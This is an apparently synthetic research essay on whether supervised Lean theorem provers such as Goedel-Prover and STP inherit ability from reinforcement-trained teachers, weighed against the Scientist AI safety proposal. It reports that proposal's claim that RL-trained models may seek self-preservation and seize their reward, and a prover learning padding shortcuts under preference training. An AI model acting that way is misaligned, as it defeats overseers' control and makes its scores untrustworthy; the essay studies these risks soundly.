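# Distillation from reinforcement-trained teachers as a confound in comparisons of supervised theorem provers

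## What a supervised prover is meant to show, and how its teacher can confuse the result

A neural theorem prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. Most recent provers write in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Developers train provers mainly by having them predict finished proofs or by rewarding them for writing proofs that Lean accepts. Many of the strongest provers are trained both ways. Some are trained only to predict proofs, and these also matter to some AI safety researchers, who hope to build capable systems that predict and never learn from reward.

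*Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained one such prover only to predict the proofs it was given. It solved 57.6% of a standard problem set, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, the previous open-source leader, which was trained with reward. But DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL had written the first proofs that the new prover learned from. We can't tell from the score whether learning to predict proofs is enough, or whether the new prover inherited the benefit of its teacher's reward training.

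### Proofs, the verifier and the ways of training

A Lean file contains a theorem's statement followed by its proof. The line `theorem swap (a b : ℕ) (h : a = b) : b = a := h.symm` states that if two natural numbers a and b are equal, then b equals a, and `h.symm` proves this by reversing the assumed equality. Lean's proof checker, the verifier, either accepts a proof or rejects it with an error message. If an author marks a gap with `sorry`, Lean compiles the file with a warning, but the theorem still lacks a proof. The verifier does not check whether the Lean statement captures the intended problem. Lin and colleagues, who translated a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, used a separate language model to judge that.

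Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on chosen examples. Let x be a theorem and y a given proof of it, cut into tokens (short pieces of text) y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which falls as the model gives a higher probability to each next token of the given proof. The proof lies in a file before the training run starts, and the loss does not depend on what the model would have written by itself. A *supervised prover* is a theorem-proving model whose own training only predicts given proofs in this way and contains no reward term.

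*Reward optimization* is training that changes a model's weights to raise a score given to its own outputs. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the standard form. For a prover the quantity to raise is

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where r is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. Here y comes from the model itself, so what the model can learn next depends on what it can already do.

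The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of proofs for the same theorem and scores each with the verifier. It then makes the proofs that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 problems at every training step, for a total of 8,192 proofs per step. If all 32 attempts at a theorem fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that theorem, a weakness that Narozniak, Biau and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Distilling LLM Feedback for Lean Theorem Proving*.

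Expert iteration falls between the two methods. A model samples proofs for many theorems, the verifier rejects the incorrect ones, and developers fine-tune a model on the rest, then repeat the cycle with the improved model. Each fine-tuning step uses the supervised loss above, but the training data contains only proofs that Lean accepted. Whether this selection already amounts to reward optimization is a separate question.

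Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier or differently prompted version of the student. Distillation is common because human-written Lean proofs are scarce. Narozniak and colleagues describe the current standard recipe as supervised fine-tuning, on examples from human experts or a stronger language model, followed by reinforcement learning. The word "supervised" therefore describes the form of the loss but not the source of the examples.

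### The benchmarks

Two problem sets, miniF2F and PutnamBench, recur in this literature. miniF2F contains 488 Lean statements, ranging from school mathematics to the International Mathematical Olympiad, split evenly into a validation set and a test set. Each of the 244 test problems is worth 0.4 percentage points. PutnamBench draws on the William Lowell Putnam competition for undergraduates and is much harder. Lin and colleagues counted 644 problems in it and Ren and colleagues 658, so the number solved should be reported with the total.

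Provers usually get many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled proofs is accepted. If each independent attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 81% at p = 0.1 and k = 16. The number of attempts therefore matters a good deal when comparing provers. The largest model of Ren and colleagues solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test set at pass@32 and 88.9% at pass@8192, about 16 more problems with the same weights. It also solved 49 of the 658 Putnam problems. A few months later, a far smaller model in *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) solved 88.1% of miniF2F at pass@32, leaving only about 29 unsolved test problems to distinguish strong provers.

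### The claim about systems that only predict

The wider interest in supervised provers comes from a proposal in AI safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous AI agent needs intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. Reinforcement learning tends to supply the goals, since it trains a model to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The paper argues that a sufficiently capable model trained this way would have reason to preserve itself and even to seize control of its own reward. It also argues that training a model to fit observed data creates no preference among outcomes, and it therefore proposes building AI that has intelligence but no goals.

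Their design, Scientist AI, has two parts: a world model that proposes explanations for the data, and an inference machine that estimates the probability of a possible answer Y given a question X. In the short term, the group plans to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail, a system that estimates whether another AI's action could do harm. In the long term, they plan to train from scratch, which they say "eliminates the risks arising from RL".

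The later paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about training. It requires a fixed dataset and forbids any signal that rewards or selects the model because of what would follow from deploying its answers. The model's deployed outputs may not feed back into the same training run. The central component, now called the Predictor, does not start from a pre-trained language model. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio pursues the plan, the only training signal is how well the model's probabilities match the dataset.

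Such a Predictor could still be used for mathematics. An outer program would query it for proof attempts, check them in Lean and keep those that pass. The 2026 paper puts this kind of activity in explicit code around the Predictor, and gives a proof sketch that raises confidence in a conjecture as an example of a useful explanation. The claim to be tested is then that a system that only predicts, combined with a verifier, could match the reasoning of models trained with reward.

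The Scientist AI papers offer arguments on this point but no measurements. Bengio and colleagues (2026) claim that a good Predictor would keep all the expressive power of an ordinary next-token model, but say they do not test this empirically. Even if they are right, a next-token model is only the starting point for today's reasoning models, which developers then improve with reinforcement learning. It is still unknown whether prediction can also reach the skill that reinforcement learning adds.

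Theorem proving is a convenient test because the verifier is exact and the outer program can be very simple, but it is an indirect one. A supervised prover predicts the next token of a proof, while the Predictor estimates whether statements are true and should spread probability over competing explanations. A successful supervised prover would therefore support one premise of the plan but leave the rest untested.

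It is also unclear whether the plan excludes rewards from Lean. Lean's verdict depends on the proof and not on anything that happens in the world after someone reads it, so the 2026 requirement, read narrowly, might allow such a reward. But the same paper says that training updates should depend only on the fixed dataset and the prior, which rules out GRPO because it trains on fresh samples from the model. The 2025 plan also relies on generative flow networks, models that learn to produce objects in proportion to a reward. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from maximizing the reward, which can settle on any one good answer instead of seeking out all of them. So their plan also uses scores on the model's own samples, though it does not train the model to maximize them.

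The answer affects how much it would cost to build AI this way. If prediction suffices, a developer needs data, computing power and a verifier. If prediction only passes on skill that reward produced, someone must first pay to train the reward-optimized teacher and take the risks that Scientist AI is meant to avoid. The predictor's next improvement may then have to wait for a better teacher. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe companies and states under heavy pressure to compete, and they hope that a safe way to obtain many of AI's benefits would make global coordination easier. That is harder to hope for if developing the safe system still requires training an unsafe one.

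### The confound

A confound is a second factor that changes together with the one under study, so either could explain the result. In these comparisons, the factor under study is the training method and the confound is the teacher. When a student does well after learning from a reward-optimized model, its score may reflect the method or skill that the teacher gained through reward, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

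A student can outperform its teacher even if all its training proofs came from that teacher. Suppose the teacher proves a certain theorem once in ten attempts. Given sixteen attempts, it will produce at least one correct proof about four times out of five. The student trains only on the correct proofs, so it can learn to produce in one attempt what the teacher produced only occasionally, and it can do this across hundreds of thousands of theorems.

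Narozniak and colleagues faced the same problem on a small scale and controlled for it. In their method, a student model attempts a Lean proof, and Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, reads the attempt and writes a few instructions for doing better. The student then learns to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that has those instructions in its prompt. When reinforcement learning followed this training, a 9-billion-parameter model proved 75% of held-out theorems at the first attempt, against 59% with reinforcement learning alone. Some of those 16 points could come from the training method and some from information supplied by Claude, so the researchers replaced Claude with a frozen copy of the student, which adds no outside knowledge. The combination still reached a higher peak than reinforcement learning alone, so the method itself seems to contribute something. Most comparisons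 between supervised and reward-trained provers lack such a control.

One objection is that the teacher's reward training may not matter much. Narozniak and colleagues cite evidence that GRPO mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce, and adds few new ones. If so, a developer could have obtained the teacher's proofs by sampling enough times from the model before reward training.

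I think this objection changes the question more than it removes it.

Suppose that reward training raised the chance of proving some theorem from one in a thousand to one in ten per attempt. Sixteen attempts would then succeed 81% of the time, up from less than 2%, and the untrained model would need about 1,700 attempts to match that. Sampling takes a lot of compute even in a supervised recipe. Lin and colleagues used 64 H100 processors for 6 hours, or 384 processor-hours, to make sixteen attempts at each of 1.78 million statements, while one pass of training took 48 processor-hours. A hundredfold increase in sampling would take roughly 40,000 processor-hours a round. With these odds, which are invented but not absurd, reward training greatly reduces the number of attempts needed but adds no new ability, and a student that learns from the teacher's proofs gets that reduction without doing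 any reward training itself.

### Four senses of "trained without reward"

Much of the disagreement over these provers comes from the phrase "trained without reward", which can mean at least four things. Each meaning below adds a condition to the one above it.

| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No reward in the student's loss | Goedel-Prover's supervised model, which learned first from a reward-trained prover's proofs |
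| 2 | Also no training text by a reward-optimized model | A chat model with a history of reinforcement learning, fine-tuned only on human-written Lean proofs |
| 3 | Also no starting weights shaped by a reward-optimized model | A model pre-trained on human text, then fine-tuned on those of its own proofs that Lean accepts |
| 4 | Also no selection of sampled proofs by a verifier | The same pre-trained model, fine-tuned only on human-written Lean proofs |

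The example for Condition 3 holds only if expert iteration does not count as reward optimization. If it does, the model's accepted proofs come from a reward-optimized model after the first round, and the example also fails Condition 2. All four conditions concern training, so a prover that meets Condition 4 may still use Lean at test time to check which of its attempts are correct. The claim about combining prediction with a verifier assumes that it will.

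The two versions of Scientist AI differ in which conditions they meet. The short-term plan, which fine-tunes an existing frontier model, fails Condition 3 if reinforcement learning shaped that model, and it meets Condition 2 only if no reward-optimized model wrote the fine-tuning text. The 2026 design comes close to meeting Conditions 3 and 4 because it rules out pre-trained starting weights and training on the model's own deployed outputs. Whether it meets Condition 2 is less clear. Its dataset may record a proven statement as fact regardless of who found the proof, so a theorem from a reward-trained prover would seem to qualify once Lean had accepted it. A prover that meets only Condition 1 therefore provides little evidence about the long-term plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments starting from a pre-trained language model could provide evidence about the reasoning accuracy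 of their approach, but such experiments would need to separate what the new training adds from what the starting weights already contained.

### Four routes from teacher to student

A teacher's reward training can reach a student by four routes. A prover's *lineage*, meaning all the models whose weights or outputs went into it, may include several of these routes.

The plainest route is through proofs. Ren and colleagues trained their large prover of 671 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, collected the proofs it sampled along the way and fine-tuned a model of 7 billion parameters on them. (They then gave the small model reinforcement learning of its own, so it is not a supervised prover.)

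Reasoning traces are the natural-language working that a model writes before its formal proof, and a student can learn skill from them even when the proof comes from elsewhere. For their large prover, Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, plan each proof in words and split it into smaller steps, which a separate 7-billion-parameter prover then filled in. They joined each plan to the finished proof to produce hundreds of examples of *cold-start data*, the supervised examples a model trains on just before reinforcement learning. They report that the Kimina-Prover team instead started with complete formal proofs and had general-purpose reasoning models write the thinking that might have led to them. Even if a person had written every proof in such a dataset, the student would still learn from a model how to arrive at one.

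The choice of problems is easier to overlook. Ren and colleagues built their cold-start data from theorems that the smaller prover could not prove whole, though it could prove every step separately. For reinforcement learning, they kept problems that were hard but solvable for the fine-tuned model. Such selection gives a student exercises of graded difficulty, but it depends on what an earlier model could do. If that model gained its ability through reinforcement learning, the selection of exercises also depends on reinforcement learning.

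The last route is through the starting weights of the model being fine-tuned. If those weights come from reinforcement learning, the student inherits its effects before fine-tuning begins. A student can avoid this route and still be affected through others. Lin and colleagues started every round of fine-tuning from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base rather than the reinforcement-trained version, so their student trained on the teacher's proofs without inheriting its weights.

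Condition 2 closes the first two routes and Condition 3 closes the last, but none of the four conditions fully closes the route through the choice of problems. For example, a reward-trained model could sort human-written theorems by difficulty and drop those it rated too hard to prove, without writing any training text. A student fine-tuned on the human proofs of the remaining theorems would still satisfy Condition 4.

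## Goedel-Prover: supervised training on proofs from a reinforcement-trained model

Lin and colleagues wanted to train a prover on far more Lean proofs than anyone had published. The Lean Workbook, a public set of about 140,000 competition-style problems in Lean, included proofs for only 15,700. Problems in ordinary language were plentiful, so the team translated them into Lean and had a series of provers search for proofs.

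Two language models produced the translations. One learned its style from the Lean Workbook and the other from 170,000 translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Together they produced 1.64 million statements. The wording of a statement could affect whether the final prover proved it. For one problem about an even function, the prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on the Workbook-style version and in none of 16 on the Claude-style version. Training on both styles gave 57.6% on miniF2F at pass@32, compared with 56.5% and 56.2% for training on one style alone.

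### The first proofs and the rounds that followed

Lin and colleagues first sampled sixteen candidate proofs per statement from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL and checked them in Lean. For each solved statement, they kept one correct proof, chosen at random if there were several. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base on these proofs to get the first student. They then used expert iteration, adding each student's correct proofs to the training set for the next. The eighth round produced the model that scored 57.6%.

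The teacher wrote about 93,000 proofs for the first student's training set, covering 20,600 Lean Workbook statements and 72,400 newly translated ones. By the eighth round, the set held about 945,000 model-written proofs and 104,000 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. Lin and colleagues describe adding new proofs to the old ones and do not mention removing the teacher's. A student's proof may still have replaced the teacher's for some statements, since the team kept only one proof per statement.

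The teacher therefore generated about a tenth of the final set, but its influence was larger than that share. The first student was trained only on the teacher's proofs and then generated training data for the second, so every later proof came from a model trained directly or indirectly on the teacher's proofs. Most of the growth also came from new statements rather than better provers. The pool of translated problems grew from 140,000 to 1.64 million between the first round and the eighth, while the share with a proof rose only from 52% to 56%. The teacher was never run on most of the new statements, and it might have proved many of them.

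The Lean Workbook allows a fairer comparison, because its 140,000 statements were available from the start. The teacher proved 20,600 of them, and the students raised the total to 29,700. The students had many more attempts, but that probably explains only a little of the increase. V1.5-RL's score on miniF2F rises only from 50.0% to 51.6% when it gets 128 attempts instead of 32, while the students' total on the Workbook is 44% above the teacher's. The students therefore seem to have gone well beyond the teacher, although the teacher had already proved about seven in ten of the statements eventually solved.

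### How much reinforcement learning had added to the teacher

The student would also have learned something from the proofs of a teacher trained without reinforcement learning. To estimate the size of the confound, we need to know how much reinforcement learning changed the teacher. DeepSeek released the model from both before and after that stage, as V1.5-SFT and V1.5-RL, so anyone can compare them.

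Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 in three stages. They first continued pre-training a mathematical language model on mathematical text and code, with an emphasis on Lean and other formal languages, to get V1.5-Base. They then fine-tuned it on about 9.6 million Lean proof sequences, a dataset they had expanded through expert iteration, to get V1.5-SFT. Finally, they applied GRPO, with 32 attempts at each of about 4,500 theorems that V1.5-SFT could prove some of the time. A penalty kept the model's probabilities close to those of V1.5-SFT.

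The table lists the miniF2F test scores that Xin and colleagues report for the two checkpoints (saved versions of the model). It also includes Goedel-Prover's score wherever Lin and colleagues report one.

| Attempts per problem | V1.5-SFT | V1.5-RL | Gain from RL | Goedel-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48.2% | 50.0% | 1.8 points | 57.6% |
| 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% | 1.2 points | not reported |
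| 3,200 | 53.3% | 54.9% | 1.6 points | 62.7% |
| 25,600 | 55.8% | 58.4% | 2.6 points | 64.7% |
| 102,400 | 57.4% | 60.2% | 2.8 points | not reported |

A gain of 1.8 points is four or five problems out of 244. Repeated runs of either checkpoint at 32 attempts per problem vary by about half a point, so the gain is probably real, although all those runs use the same problems and the same two checkpoints.

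The simplest estimate assumes that the student inherited the teacher's whole gain from reinforcement learning, and by that estimate the confound looks small on miniF2F. At 32 attempts, Goedel-Prover beats V1.5-SFT by 9.4 points, and the teacher's gain of 1.8 points would explain about a fifth of that lead. At 25,600 attempts, the teacher's gain would explain 2.6 of the 8.9 points, or nearly three tenths. Something else, such as the new statements or the repeated rounds of training, would explain most of the lead in both cases.

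But this estimate assumes that the teacher's gain passes unchanged from one student to the next. The gain could grow if a slightly better teacher supplies proofs that help the first student find more proofs, which in turn help the second. It could also shrink if later students would have found the same proofs anyway. Distinguishing these cases would require a second series of students with a different first teacher.

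### Does the small average gain hide a larger one?

*FormalMATH* (2025) reports a much larger gap between the two DeepSeek checkpoints on its benchmark. At 128 attempts, V1.5-SFT scores 42.1% and V1.5-RL scores 48.8%, a difference of 6.6 points before rounding. At 3,200 attempts, the scores are 46.8% and 50.4%. With the same numbers of attempts, Goedel-Prover scores 48.0% and 49.4%, slightly below its teacher each time. Its lead over V1.5-SFT is smaller than the teacher's gain from reinforcement learning, so on this benchmark alone, inheritance could account for the whole lead.

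Goedel-Prover also fails to beat its teacher on more advanced material. On ProofNet, a benchmark from undergraduate textbooks that uses Mathlib's abstract definitions, Lin and colleagues report 15.2% for the final student and 16.0% for V1.5-RL. Adding Mathlib to the training data raised an earlier student's ProofNet score from 13.3% to 15.6% but lowered its miniF2F score from 56.6% to 54.1%. *FormalML* (2025), which tests provers on completing steps of proofs in the theory of machine learning, reports 39.0% for Goedel-Prover at pass@32, 52.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and 57.7% for STP, a competing prover from the same DeepSeek line.

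The student outscores V1.5-RL on problems like those it trained on. On 250 translated problems that Lin and colleagues held back from their own collection, it scored 61.2% and V1.5-RL scored 53.6%. Its lead on miniF2F, which also consists largely of competition-style problems, happens to be the same 7.6 points. Much of the miniF2F lead probably comes from practice on a very large number of similar problems. If so, the student didn't inherit that part of its score from the teacher's reward training. But that part is also weak evidence about prediction as a training method, since a reward-trained prover might have gained as much from the same problems.

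An average score can also hide changes in which theorems a model solves. A net gain of four problems might mean four new ones and none lost, or twenty new ones and sixteen lost. In the second case, reinforcement learning would have changed the teacher much more than its score suggests, and the students would have started from a rather different set of proofs.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) applied GRPO to V1.5-SFT with settings close to DeepSeek's. They trained on 9,600 theorems, mostly from the Lean Workbook, and tested the model on 200 held-out theorems. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate substantially when the model had between one and sixteen attempts. The gain shrank with more attempts, and at the largest budgets, up to 512 attempts, the reinforcement-trained model did worse than V1.5-SFT.

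To find out why, He and colleagues ranked each theorem's correct proofs by their probability under V1.5-SFT, then checked which had become more probable after training. GRPO often raised the probability of proofs that were already common and almost never raised that of the rarest ones. This matters because a prover needs many attempts to solve a theorem whose correct proofs are all rare.

During its single pass through the 9,600 training theorems, the model solved 7,860 with 32 attempts at each, compared with 7,707 for V1.5-SFT without any updates. The net gain was 153 theorems, or 2%. The model was still changing during the pass, so these totals don't measure the finished model, but they are close to what one would expect from the miniF2F scores.

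If DeepSeek's own training worked the same way, reinforcement learning mostly made the teacher quicker at proving theorems that V1.5-SFT could already prove. The Goedel team took sixteen samples per statement, within the range where He and colleagues found a clear benefit. With more sampling, V1.5-SFT might then have supplied proofs of most of the same theorems, though the proofs themselves could have differed. The team kept one correct proof per statement at random, and a teacher that favors its most common proofs would give the student a narrower set of examples.

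Xin and colleagues instead interpret their results as a "genuine enhancement of fundamental capabilities", because the gain from reinforcement learning persists as the number of attempts increases. Their miniF2F scores support this, since the gain grows from 1.8 points at 32 attempts to 2.8 at 102,400. It reaches 3.7 points with a tree search that extends partial proofs. But their ProofNet scores fit the claim less well. On the test set, the gain falls from 2.3 points at 128 attempts to zero at 25,600, where both checkpoints solve 23.7% of the problems.

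He and colleagues did not test the teacher, V1.5-RL, either. DeepSeek had not released its training theorems, so they assembled their own, and used a lower learning rate and only one pass through the data. Their test set is also small, at 200 theorems. Their result makes it less likely that V1.5-RL had learned to prove a large class of new theorems, but can't rule that out.

I estimate that the teacher's reinforcement learning accounts for around two percentage points of Goedel-Prover's 57.6% on miniF2F. I would not apply that estimate to FormalMATH, where reinforcement learning helped the teacher more and the student gained less.

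Someone could test how much the choice of checkpoint affects the student by repeating the first round with V1.5-SFT as the teacher and training a student on the proofs it finds. At the sampling speed that Lin and colleagues report, sixteen attempts at each of the 280,000 statements in that round would take about 60 H100 GPU-hours. Running all eight rounds would take far more compute, but the first would be enough to show the effect. Lin and colleagues do not report such a run.

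### Adding reinforcement learning to the student

Another way to check for inherited skill is to train the student itself with reinforcement learning. If it has already gained most of the benefit from its teacher, this training should improve it little.

Lin and colleagues tried this in two forms. One was direct preference optimization, in which a model trains on pairs of outputs and learns to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The team took 30,000 problems that Goedel-Prover had solved in one to four of sixteen attempts, and paired a correct proof with an incorrect one for each. The model soon learned the shortcut of filling its proofs with `all_goals`, which applies a command to every open goal, and `try`, which ignores the command if it fails. The team then preferred the shortest correct proofs to try to discourage this padding.

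Lin and colleagues also trained Goedel-Prover with GRPO, giving a reward of +8 for a correct proof and −8 for an incorrect one. Four runs on problems of different difficulty scored between 58.2% and 60.4% on miniF2F, up from 57.6%. The best run used problems that the student solved at most half the time. Its gain of 2.8 points is probably slightly overstated, because the team compared the runs by their final test scores. The average reward kept rising during training, but pass@16 leveled off after about 20 steps. They suggest that this is because GRPO rewards a model for solving the same problem more often, while pass@k only measures whether it solves the problem at least once in k attempts.

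In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave V1.5-SFT and Goedel-Prover similar further training, so the effect of reinforcement learning can be compared across the two. They first continued supervised training on new proofs and on Claude-written examples of a model noticing and correcting its own mistakes, then applied GRPO. The table shows miniF2F scores at pass@32.

| Starting model | At the start | After more supervised training | After RL | Gain from RL |
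|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1.5-SFT | 48.2% | 54.9% | 56.6% | 1.7 points |
| Goedel-Prover | 57.6% | 58.2% | 59.8% | 1.6 points |

Reinforcement learning improved both models by almost the same amount, and DeepSeek's own prover had gained about as much from it. At 128 attempts, the model that began as V1.5-SFT gained 2.3 points and the one that began as Goedel-Prover gained 1.7, a difference of one or two problems. Goedel-Prover therefore doesn't appear to have already exhausted the benefits of reinforcement learning.

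Still, this is only weak evidence that Goedel-Prover inherited little. Zhang and colleagues collected some of their new proofs by sampling from DeepSeek's prover and from Goedel-Prover. The model that started as V1.5-SFT had therefore learned from Goedel-Prover's outputs before reinforcement learning began, so the comparison was no longer between one model with a reward-trained ancestor and one without. Reinforcement learning also works on the student's own current failures, so it could add a couple of points even to a student that had inherited everything it could from its teacher.

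The supervised stage helped the weaker model much more. It raised V1.5-SFT by 6.7 points, about four times as much as the reinforcement learning that followed. The supervised stage added only 0.6 points to Goedel-Prover, which had already trained on far more proofs. For these 7-billion-parameter provers, a good supply of new proofs seems to have helped more than reinforcement learning.

I would be cautious about applying this to later systems. Zhang and colleagues consider the underlying DeepSeek model weak compared with the general-purpose models that have gained most from reinforcement learning, and they say they did not see all of the stronger gains they had hoped for. They also found that the model's self-correction faded during reinforcement learning. A teacher that gains twenty points from reinforcement learning would have much more to pass on than one that gains two. Lin and colleagues'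 conference paper claims the best results as of April 5, 2025, but within months *Goedel-Prover-V2* scored about thirty points higher with a recipe that included reinforcement learning.

### Which conditions Goedel-Prover meets

Goedel-Prover's supervised model meets Condition 1. It fails Condition 2 because V1.5-RL generated its first training proofs, and it therefore also fails Conditions 3 and 4. The versions that Lin et al. and Zhang et al. trained with GRPO fail even Condition 1.

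Goedel-Prover's starting weights don't rule it out, since Xin and colleagues describe only pre-training for V1.5-Base, with no reward stage. If V1.5-SFT had written the first proofs, the same recipe might have met Conditions 2 and 3, provided that expert iteration doesn't count as reward optimization. It would still have failed Condition 4, because Lean selected the proofs in every round.

Even then, a reward-trained model might have influenced Goedel-Prover one step earlier. Xin and colleagues trained V1.5-SFT on proofs to which DeepSeek-Coder V2, a much larger code model, had added natural-language reasoning. If reinforcement learning had shaped DeepSeek-Coder V2, V1.5-SFT could have passed some of that model's skill on to Goedel-Prover without being trained on a reward itself.

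## STP: whether selecting proofs with a verifier is already reward optimization

Goedel-Prover's first proofs came from a model that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) has no such teacher. It starts from V1.5-SFT, DeepSeek's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, yet it scores about as high as Goedel-Prover. In *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a single model generates theorems, tries to prove them, and trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. This is good evidence that prediction suffices if training on accepted proofs is only prediction, but not if it is a form of reward optimization, because STP would then be another reward-trained prover.

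### How STP trains

Expert iteration tends to run out of new proofs. In one experiment by Dong and Ma, the model made 2.5 million attempts at statements it had not yet proved, and only 131 succeeded. Training on 131 proofs changes a model very little, so Dong and Ma had the model write itself exercises closer to its level.

The same weights serve as conjecturer and prover, depending on the prompt. The conjecturer receives a theorem the model has already proved, its proof, and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related statement. For example, given 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it proposed (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ. The prover then makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and each unproved statement in the training collection, and Lean checks every attempt.

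The prover trains on its accepted proofs from the last three rounds, except proofs of statements that it proved in half or more of its attempts. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. Dong and Ma also discard conjectures that seem hard only because the statement is cluttered. They favor conjectures that resemble the unproved statements, because in early experiments the conjecturer drifted toward algebra exercises.

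The main run lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. By the end, STP had proved 28.5% of about 89,000 Lean Workbook statements, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system based on expert iteration. Many of the rest have no proof as written. Dong and Ma examined 20 of them and judged 13 to be unprovable. Training on the conjectures also raised the final model's score on miniF2F, a separate benchmark, from 58.3% to 61.2% at 128 attempts per problem.

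### Scores and lineage

The table compares miniF2F test scores for STP, its starting model and Goedel-Prover.

| Attempts per problem | V1.5-SFT | Goedel-Prover | STP, Lean Workbook only | STP, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.4% | not reported | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| 3,200 | 53.3% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| 25,600 | 55.8% | 64.7% | not reported | 67.6% |

STP gained 11 to 12 points over V1.5-SFT. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning added 1 to 3 points to the same weights, though it used only about 4,500 theorems and presumably far less sampling.

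STP's lead over Goedel-Prover is less secure. Its full run also trained on the validation problems of miniF2F and ProofNet, and in the second half of that run Dong and Ma strongly favored conjectures that resembled them. A shorter run of 24 rounds, on the Lean Workbook alone, finished about four problems behind Goedel-Prover at 3,200 attempts. Even that run had some exposure to the validation problems, because V1.5-SFT had already trained on them.

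Kim and Yun (2026) ran their own tests of both provers in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. At 32 attempts, Goedel-Prover solved 56.9% of miniF2F and 15.6% of ProofNet, while STP solved 55.9% and 17.2%. They may have used a weaker version of STP than the one in the table's last column. The model card for the public weights, Dong and Ma's *STP model Lean* (2025), reports 61.7% at 3,200 attempts and lists no validation problems in the training data.

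Dong and Ma state in both the paper and the model card that they started from V1.5-SFT, so STP used neither the weights nor the proofs of V1.5-RL. A prover can therefore perform at Goedel-Prover's level without a teacher trained with GRPO.

Other influences remain, because V1.5-SFT had already learned from DeepSeek's own expert iteration and from comments written by DeepSeek-Coder V2. Dong and Ma's sample proof is Lean code without comments, so any skill from DeepSeek-Coder V2 probably reached STP through the starting weights rather than through reasoning written at test time.

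In a second experiment, Dong and Ma fine-tuned Llemma-7b, a general mathematical language model, on human-written proofs in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and then ran STP for 58 rounds. The model's miniF2F score rose gradually, and it proved more training statements than expert iteration did from the same checkpoints. A DeepSeek chat model translated the training statements into Isabelle but wrote none of the proofs. The scores aren't directly comparable with those in Lean, because Dong and Ma switched off several of Isabelle's strongest automatic tools to save computing time. Still, the experiment suggests that STP works without DeepSeek's prover weights.

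### The link between selection and reward

Take one theorem, and let π(y) be the probability that the model writes proof y. With r(y) again 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise, the model's success rate is p = Σ π(y) r(y). The simplest form of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, samples proofs from the model and moves the weights in the direction that raises p fastest:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\,].$$

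Supervised training on accepted proofs uses samples from a different distribution, q(y) = π(y) r(y) / p, which contains only the proofs that Lean accepts. Its gradient at the moment of sampling is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\,] = \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\,] = \frac{\nabla p}{p}.$$

The policy gradient and supervised training on accepted proofs move the weights in the same direction, and only the size of the step differs. Suppose the verifier accepts each attempt with probability p = 0.02, so that 100 attempts give about two accepted proofs. The policy gradient averages over all 100 attempts, 98 of which contribute nothing. Supervised training averages over only the two accepted proofs, so its gradient is 50 times as large.

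GRPO also makes rejected proofs less likely, which supervised training does not do directly. This difference is smaller than it appears, because subtracting a fixed baseline from every score gives failures a negative weight without changing the average direction of the update.

The equality covers only the first step, because the model then changes while the file of accepted proofs stays the same. A second result compares where the two kinds of training end up. Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting distribution π₀. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The distribution with the best balance of reward and penalty is

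$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

Each accepted proof gets the same extra factor, exp(1/β), so accepted proofs keep their relative probabilities. The new success rate is

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

For a theorem with p = 0.02, the success rate rises only to 5.3% under a strong penalty of β = 1, but to 99.8% with β = 0.1. As β shrinks toward zero, the failures disappear and the distribution approaches q, the target of supervised training on accepted proofs. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit.

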